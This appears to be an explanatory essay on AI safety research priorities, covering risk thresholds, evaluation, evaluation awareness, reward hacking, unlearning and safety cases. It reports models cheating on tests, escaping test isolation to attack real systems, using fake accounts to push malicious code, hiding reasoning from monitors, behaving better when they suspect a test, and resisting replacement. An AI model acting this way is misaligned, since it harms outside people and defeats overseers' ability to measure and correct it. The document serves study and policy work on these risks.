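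The comparison with aircraft makers works best where sharing carries little risk. A competitor can learn little about building a better plane from a report on a cracked part, but a report on how someone got a model to plan a cyberattack may help other attackers do the same, and it may reveal how the developer's safeguards work. Aircraft makers also have less choice about sharing, since public investigators examine serious crashes and publish their findings.

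A regulator could change the result by penalizing developers that withhold their records. In the game, a penalty above 1.5 would make sharing each side's best choice even when the cost of sharing is 3. This could work for two companies in the same country, but no regulator has that power over both the United States and China.

Rival countries might still cooperate if they expect to face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose each side shares as long as the other does and stops for good once the other withholds. A side that withholds then saves 1.5 in the first round and loses an extra 0.5 in every later one. Continuing to share is worthwhile for a side that gives each round at least 75% as much weight as the one before. But each side must be able to tell whether the other is sharing, and a developer that reports no incidents may have had none or hidden them. Countries may therefore need to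 work on verification before they exchange incident records, even though the records are closer to what Boeing and Airbus share.

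## Risk assessment in the 2025 agenda

The Singapore Consensus concludes that the tests available in 2025 could not rule out any given harmful ability or behaviour. Its section on risk assessment lists seven research topics: audits and benchmarks, effects on society and how to forecast them, secure infrastructure for evaluators, the safety of the wider system around a model, the science of measurement, dangerous capabilities and propensities, and loss of control.

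### Risk thresholds, audits and benchmarks

Many release decisions depend on risk thresholds. To set one, a company chooses something it can measure, such as a model's score on a hacking test, picks a level, and decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches that level. Deciding in advance matters because a company with a finished product and a competitor close behind will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

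Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

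The threshold led to stronger safeguards, as intended, but it left much to judgement because "sufficiently minimised" sets no numerical limit. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit of 2024, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Lawmakers increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies still largely set their own thresholds, though Song and colleagues had hoped that competitors would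 share them or work on them together.

A risk threshold is useful only if the test behind it is reliable. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, while audits are broader examinations that may also cover a developer's methods and records. Song and colleagues saw two main problems with both: they leave out much of the complexity of real use, and small changes in their design can alter the results, as researchers found when they tried to measure the values of AI systems. Developers can also game a test if they know what is in it. The 2025 report therefore recommends better tests, automated tests that keep changing, and common procedures for different organisations. It also recommends finding ways for audits to influence a company's decisions.

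By late 2026, outside evaluators were testing some leading models before release, but developers largely set the conditions. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, examined the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to do AI research. METR used the model through an API, which let it send requests and receive answers. Anthropic also gave it some information, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

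METR did the work without payment, which removes one reason to please Anthropic. But Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, and it supplied some of the evidence. METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary, so readers can judge its independence, though they cannot see what the edits changed.

### The science of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, had only recently reached AI risk assessment when Song and colleagues wrote. They found that existing tests generally lacked precision and common standards, and that evaluators often could not repeat a result. Many tests were also weak in one or more kinds of validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure:

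- **Internal validity** means that a score reflects the ability in question and not a quirk of the test. A model that passes a programming test by finding the answer key has not shown that it can program.
- **External validity** means that the result also holds outside the test. A model may do well on tidy programming exercises and badly on a company's old and poorly documented software.
- **Construct validity** means that the test captures an abstract idea such as deception. Counting a model's false statements does not measure deception if most of them are honest mistakes.

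Cheating by AI models has made internal validity a practical problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor misses by checking it against examples that staff had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

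Better measurement would also save money and effort, because a developer that can estimate a risk only roughly has to leave a large safety margin. Song and colleagues note that most quantitative methods come from insurance, where they work well for losses that people can express in money. They work less well for harms that arise when several risks interact, so The Singapore Consensus calls for methods designed for AI.

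If a developer asks a model 300 times to help plan a cyberattack and it refuses every time, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's true failure rate is below about 1%. A model with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of refusing 300 times in a row. That chance is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher.

As a rule of thumb, if a model completes *n* trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A rate below 1% could still mean up to 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure.

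The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the developer wrote only ten scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, the model may have refused all the versions of a scenario for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide no more evidence than ten would, and the developer can conclude from ten trials without a failure only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

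Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Attackers try many phrasings, split a task into harmless-looking parts and come back the next day, so a test made up of blunt requests may give a precise result that does not matter much.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a test with realistic requests fails this last condition if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The 2025 report does not treat it as a separate topic, but it had become a central problem for evaluators by late 2026.

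In December, AISI described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) how the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

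If the same share applied to the 300 clean trials above, the model would have considered that it might be in a test in all but 12 of them. If that thought changes its behaviour, only those 12 trials show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Twelve clean trials put the failure rate below about 22%, rather than below 1%. More tests of the same kind would lower that limit slowly, because only one in 25 would be informative.

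This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Evaluators need to know both how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this change with a task that tempts models to take a dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

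An evaluator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating rate by a factor of almost five. But peralice tested the effect in a single environment over a couple of days and calls the work very tentative. The 34% is not a reliable estimate of cheating in ordinary use either, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the added line.

Anthropic's own data do not show how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test. They found such signs and connected them to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the choices became better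 or worse, or by how much. An evaluator can get such an estimate by running a test with and without the cues that reveal it is a test, as peralice did, and comparing the results.

### Dangerous capabilities and propensities

Song and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. The dangerous capabilities they list include knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomous action. A model that can break into computers is mainly dangerous in the hands of a criminal, unless it also tends to do so without being asked, which makes it dangerous even when its user means no harm.

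Testing for a capability is difficult because a model may be able to do something but fail when the evaluator asks in the wrong way. The 2025 report recommends research on more reliable ways to draw out harmful abilities, and on efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed abilities that seldom show up in a laboratory.

Governments now do this testing routinely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a test result can have practical consequences. The test in that case found a capability, which is easier than ruling one out, because a single clear demonstration is enough to show that a capability exists and no number of failed attempts proves that it does not.

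Propensities are harder to test, as an incident at AISI in July 2026 showed. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common kind of security exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

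Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Ordinary users do not normally give a model a hacking task with its safeguards off, so 21% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general use.

The model's reasoning made the incident harder to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may make a developer too confident. In this case, the model behaved harmfully while mistakenly believing that real people were simulated.

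Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the model would have behaved properly if it had understood the situation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

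Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and a lower rate of misbehaviour in the same kind of test cannot show which is correct.

### Field tests and a trial with 153 novices

Even good measurements of a model are little help in predicting what people will do with it. Song and colleagues consider forecasting effects on society a central but difficult aim of risk assessment. They ask for research that combines usage data, trends in capabilities and field tests to study effects on areas such as jobs, privacy and mental health. Field tests could follow the example of drug trials, starting small under controlled conditions and then expanding to find side effects that appear only in wider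 use.

Uplift studies are field tests for misuse that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. A model may answer virology questions better than most experts but still be of little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask or cannot handle the equipment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The second group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group.

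The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: using a pipette, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers had registered the trial in advance, so they could not choose the most striking outcome afterwards.

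The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant among all participants.

Other results hint at a modest benefit:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
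|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier and got further in most tasks. They did worse where they depended on a model for exact details. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

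After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a slight hindrance and a more than twofold benefit. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose it after seeing the completion numbers.

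The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. If AI really doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, by a standard calculation. That is more than three times the size of this trial. The trial also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a group of people working together.

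The result also becomes outdated quickly. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By the end of that year, developers had released several generations of stronger models. The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks did not translate into laboratory success for novices in 2025, but it cannot show that a current model is below a risk threshold. Repeating an eight-week trial for every release would be slow and expensive, so there is reason to look for quicker tests that predict the results of full trials.

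### Estimating risks that have not occurred

Some harms are so severe that researchers should not wait for them to happen before studying them. The Singapore Consensus returns to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting until it may be too late. It recommends assessing risks early, giving outsiders more information and borrowing methods from fields such as nuclear safety and flight control, where engineers plan for accidents they have never seen. These methods, which were not yet widely used for AI in 2025, include scenario analysis, structured ways of combining expert judgements, bow-tie analysis and probabilistic risk assessment.

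A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle. Its possible causes are on the left, with the barriers that should stop each one from leading to the event. Its possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit the damage. For the incident at AISI, the event would be a model acting on real systems during a test. The causes would be open internet access and a misunderstanding of the task's limits, and the consequence would be harm to outside organisations.

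After the incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered how it designed them, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a bow-tie diagram, the internet controls and better design would be barriers on the left. Live monitoring belongs mostly on the right, because it lets staff stop a run before the damage spreads. This layout makes it easier to spot a cause or consequence without a barrier.

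Probabilistic risk assessment adds numbers to such a chain of events. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 risky tests a year and the model tries to act on outside systems in 2% of them. Network controls fail to stop 5% of these attempts, and staff fail to notice 20% of the remaining ones in time. The expected number of harmful incidents is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the model tries in 20% of tests, close to the rate in AISI's 43 runs, the expected number rises to two a year.

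The example uses invented figures, and finding real ones is the main difficulty. Engineers at a nuclear plant have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. An AI developer has few comparable records, and a new model may make them irrelevant within months. The method can still show which figure matters most and so is worth measuring first.

### Safety cases

A developer eventually has to make a decision based on its test results, forecasts and safeguards. A safety case combines these into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, for example that offering a model through a company's website will not raise the risk of serious cyberattacks above an agreed level. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, which might be that the model lacks certain abilities, that filters would block most attempts to use the others,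 and that staff would detect the remaining attempts. Each part needs evidence and a list of assumptions so that a critic can challenge a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

Song and colleagues say that a safety case should cover a system's entire life, all its safety measures, and how they interact with each other and the outside world. At the time, safety cases for AI were mainly a proposal in research papers. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

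OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. In the 2025 report, Song and colleagues describe a safety case mainly as a way to show that a system is safe. OpenAI goes further by also wanting one for the training process, during which a model can already do damage.

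Presenting evidence in a safety case does not make the evidence more reliable. If a developer supports a claim about a model's behaviour with tests that the model recognises as tests, the whole argument is weaker, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. But a safety case can force the developer to write down the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, so reviewers can question it directly.

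### Secure evaluation and system safety

Outside evaluators can check a safety case only if they can examine the model. Developers are reluctant to give them access because anyone who copies a model's parameters has in effect stolen the product. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that knows them could train its model to pass. Song and colleagues therefore propose double-blind evaluation, which hides the parameters from the evaluator and the tests from the developer.

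For example, the developer could place an encrypted copy of the model in a secure computing facility that neither side controls alone. The evaluator would load its tests there, and only the agreed results would leave the facility. Song and colleagues consider such methods feasible, but say researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires and build systems efficient enough to use. Ordinary API access hides the model's parameters from the evaluator, but it usually exposes the test questions to the developer, because they run on the developer's computers.

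The incident at AISI showed that a test facility must also protect the outside world from the model, a requirement the 2025 report hardly mentions in this context. AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests and, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, spent about two months strengthening its security before resuming most of its work around the end of September. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so strict isolation may make tests less realistic.

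Such trade-offs belong to system safety, which covers the people, procedures and incentives around a model as well as the technology. Song and colleagues ask whether a company that discovers worrying behaviour has a way to tell senior managers, and whether those managers will act on it. They also want research on risks that no test of a single model would reveal, such as those that arise when many AI systems and people interact. Companies have since written down more of their procedures, but only an audit or an incident shows whether staff follow them when they get a bad result. The 2026 report still describes audits of organisations' safety as uncommon.

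### Loss of control

Loss of control is the most disputed of the seven topics. Song and colleagues include cases where people gradually hand over control and cases where AI systems resist it. To assess the risk, they want to track the abilities that would make resistance possible: planning and acting independently, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. They also want to know how often and why systems use these abilities against their developers' wishes.

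The Singapore Consensus judged that evidence for all these abilities was growing but that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. It noted that some systems had already used their limited abilities this way in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced. It also repeated the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts were divided on the future risk, with a middle group considering it modest but serious enough to deserve attention.

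The Singapore Consensus calls for more research because of this disagreement. Among other things, it suggests estimating how likely the most promising control methods are to work. It mentions an MIT group that studied scalable oversight arranged in a chain. If such a chain had four links and each independently held 90% of the time, the whole chain would hold only about 66% of the time. People who disagree about the overall danger can debate a specific estimate like this one.

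The 2026 report repeated, almost word for word, the judgement that current capabilities were insufficient. In the month it came out, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models used several of the listed abilities outside a planned scenario and against OpenAI's wishes. People could still regain control, so the incident was not a loss of control as the two reports define it.

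## Building trustworthy systems in the 2025 agenda

The 2025 report's section on development covers how to build safer models, which is still necessary after tests reveal that a model is dangerous. The section follows the usual order of safety engineering, from specification and validation to design and then verification.

### Alignment as behaviour

Alignment commonly means making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its makers or operators intend. Song and colleagues point out that scientists still know little about what goals or values current models have, or whether they have coherent ones. Most research therefore deals only with behaviour and uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

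The narrower definition is more practical because an evaluator can count how often a model makes false statements without first settling whether it has a desire to deceive. But people can observe behaviour only in the situations they try. In any test where somebody checks, a model that has learned not to deceive people would behave identically to one that has learned only not to deceive people who are likely to check.

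Experiments at Anthropic suggest that this difficulty is real. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases that resembled a particular test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

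One possible explanation is that a model can apply a reason in more situations than it can apply an example. But the problem was far from solved by the end of the year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Reward hacking

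Developers usually cannot score what they want from a model, so they score something close to it, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Song and colleagues compare the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

The Singapore Consensus describes a case in which a model looked for flaws in how its programming work was scored. It wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to disguise them, which makes reading a model's reasoning a less reliable way to monitor it.

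Training can encourage a model to cheat. Suppose that its honest solutions to a task pass the tests 60% of the time, while cheats pass 95% of the time. If each pass earns one point, cheating earns more on average. If a reviewer gives zero points to the cheats they catch, they have to catch more than about 37% of them before honest work earns more, since 0.95 × 0.63 is about 0.6. On a harder task where honest work passes only 20% of the time, the reviewer has to catch about 79%. Developers therefore need better reviewers as they train models on harder tasks. Training also favours the cheats that reviewers miss.

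By late 2026, AI agents varied widely in how often they cheated on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

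Gray Swan considers an agent to be cheating if it tampers with a score, or if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example from Faisal's article, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The rates for Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight, so the choice of company does not fully explain the differences between models. Even at the best score, 0.8% of tasks, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). A low score may also partly reflect evaluation awareness, since Fable 5.2 cheated much less when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them but does not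 prevent a model from recognising a test.

User complaints suggest that reward hacking is only part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as "overeagerness". Nobody has verified the reports, and people who post complaints don't represent all users, so the figures don't measure how common either problem is.

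A task description can also leave out limits that a person would take for granted. An instruction to retrieve some data, for example, does not normally forbid attacking strangers' systems. Several models attacked real computer systems during security tests in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

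Song and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps by having people or programs search for unusual situations in which following the specification would lead to an unacceptable result. Even then, some boundaries are hard to draw, because a laboratory procedure may be useful for both medicine and weapons, and a series of harmless requests can add up to a harmful one.

### Conflicting preferences and assistance games

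A specification also has to reflect what people want, and Song and colleagues argue that this is difficult even when there is only one user. Most methods assume that a user's preferences are fixed and consistent, but people change their minds and contradict themselves. For example, a user may ask an assistant in the morning to stop her from shopping late at night, then ask it to order shoes at midnight. The 2025 report recommends research on systems that keep learning what a user wants, on acceptable ways to settle such conflicts, and on helping users think about their own preferences.

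Song and colleagues call disagreement between people "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". They look instead for procedures that people accept even when they dislike the outcome, as many do with voting. They suggest borrowing from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences.

That theory also shows what voting cannot do. Suppose that three people disagree about how a chatbot should answer questions about extreme diets:

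| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Answer fully | Answer with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Answer with a warning | Refuse | Answer fully |
| Chloe | Refuse | Answer fully | Answer with a warning |

Two of the three prefer a full answer to a warning, two prefer a warning to a refusal, and two prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whatever the chatbot does, a majority would rather it did something else. A developer can choose a voting rule that produces a winner, but the result then depends on which rule the developer chooses.

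Song and colleagues mention assistance games as a way to handle uncertainty about a single user's aims. In an assistance game, the AI system tries to help a person whose goal it does not know, and learns about that goal from what the person says and does.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the best train. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that she means the fastest and a 30% chance that she means the cheapest. The right train is worth 10 units to her and the wrong one 2. If the assistant books the fastest, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks first, she gets the right train but loses 1 unit to the interruption, which leaves 9. The assistant should therefore ask, unless it is more than 87.5% sure which train she wants.

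An assistant of this kind has a reason to consult people even without a separate rule requiring it, but that reason is only as good as the assistant's estimates. If it is wrongly 95% sure that a traveler wants the fastest train, it will not ask her. If she wants the train with the fewest changes and the assistant has not considered that, asking her to choose between a fast train and a cheap one will not reveal her preference.

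### Training for robustness and honesty

Once developers have a specification, they try to build a system that meets it in unfamiliar situations and under attack. Their main method is adversarial training, in which they find inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly. Song and colleagues say that attackers could still routinely get around the safeguards of modern systems. Developers can train only on attacks that they or their tools have found, so an attacker needs only one that they missed.

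People can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its parameters by training another model to imitate it. Song and colleagues found no way to prevent unwanted imitation on a large scale without a major loss of performance. They recommend research on detecting it as it happens.

Song and colleagues distinguish false statements caused by incompetence, where a model has the facts wrong, from those caused by dishonesty, where it states something it has internally assessed as false. Researchers can sometimes find this assessment by examining the model's internal workings, but otherwise they cannot measure honesty in this sense. Better training data or a requirement to cite sources may correct a model's mistakes without making it honest. Accuracy can also conflict with safety, since a correct answer may help someone planning a crime.

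Model editing is a way to correct a fault in a finished model by changing a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter users. It is more precise than broad retraining, but the tools available in 2025 were not effective enough to replace ordinary training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safeguards are especially fragile in open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune these models, that is, train them further. Each fine-tuning step slightly adjusts the model's parameters in response to a batch of examples. According to Song and colleagues, a few dozen steps on harmful data were often enough to undo the best protections.

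Safety training often hides an ability without removing it. Developers have used machine unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, but much of that knowledge tends to come back with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. Casper also helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus.

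They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, they used a small AI classifier in the final stage to identify harmless documents among those flagged, and kept them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

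O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The standard test was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a version in which the model did not see the options side by side.

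On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not decline. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

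A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if a user included it in the prompt. Another technique, circuit breaking, reduced this problem by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined two methods. The findings are also limited because the models were small and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

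O'Brien and colleagues also tried the 2025 report's suggestion of teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous topics. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering. This training often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, possibly because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

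The 2026 report, which treats open-weight models separately, states that the best unlearning methods can resist several hundred steps, compared with dozens a year earlier. This does not necessarily mean that safeguards improved, because the number depends on the safeguard, the attack and how many examples each step contains. O'Brien and colleagues use both figures in the same paper, writing that existing methods struggle beyond "a few dozen" steps and that attackers can undo them within "several hundred" or fewer.

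The Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than specialised biology because it depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

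### Leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence

Filtering removes one area of knowledge from a model that can otherwise do many things. Song and colleagues also consider limiting a system more fundamentally. They reproduce a diagram from *Keep the Future Human* with three overlapping circles: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Artificial general intelligence lies where all three overlap. The 2025 report's examples fit into the diagram as follows:

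| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| Hypothetical car that drives better than any human | High | Low | High |
| Artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

Song and colleagues consider the first two easy to control. They think the car would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive. Because systems with all three properties are the hardest to align or control, Song and colleagues propose research on building systems that lack one of them. A system without autonomy might answer questions but take no action. One without generality would know only what it needed for its field. One with limited intelligence might handle many simple office tasks but not make complicated plans.

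The diagram is more useful for thinking about loss of control than about misuse. A narrow tool for designing molecules could help a poisoner even if it had no autonomy, because the poisoner would direct it. The properties also come in degrees, and Song and colleagues do not say how much of each is safe.

Autonomy may be the easiest of the three for someone else to add. A model that only produces text becomes an agent when a programmer connects it to other software and lets it carry out its own suggestions. Companies also have little commercial reason to leave autonomy out, since Song and colleagues describe more powerful agents as a core aim of AI developers. A company could still use the idea for a particular job. For example, a hospital that wants help reading X-rays does not need a system that can also write software and send emails.

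### Guaranteed safety by design

Some researchers aim to design systems that are certain to meet their specifications, or that do so with a guaranteed probability, rather than settle for evidence that a system usually behaves well. Song and colleagues cite 2024 work by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Dalrymple also contributed to the 2025 report.

A guarantee about what a system does in the world needs three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification says which results are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system's actions will stay within the specification.

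For example, a program might control a pump that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect the patient's blood sugar, and the specification might be that blood sugar must not fall below a certain level. The verifier would look for any situation in the model where the program gives a dose that lowers blood sugar below that level. If it proved that there was none, the program would be safe in every situation the model covers.

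The main objection is that the world and the specification are both hard to formalize. The pump's world model might leave out another drug the patient takes. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk of a dangerous dose is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The proof then supports an overall limit of only about 1%, because it doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong.

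A general-purpose assistant would need a model of far more than one patient's body, including how people respond to what it tells them. Its specification would have to resolve the conflicting preferences described above. Even a perfect verifier would only check that the system meets its specification, so it would not catch errors in the specification itself.

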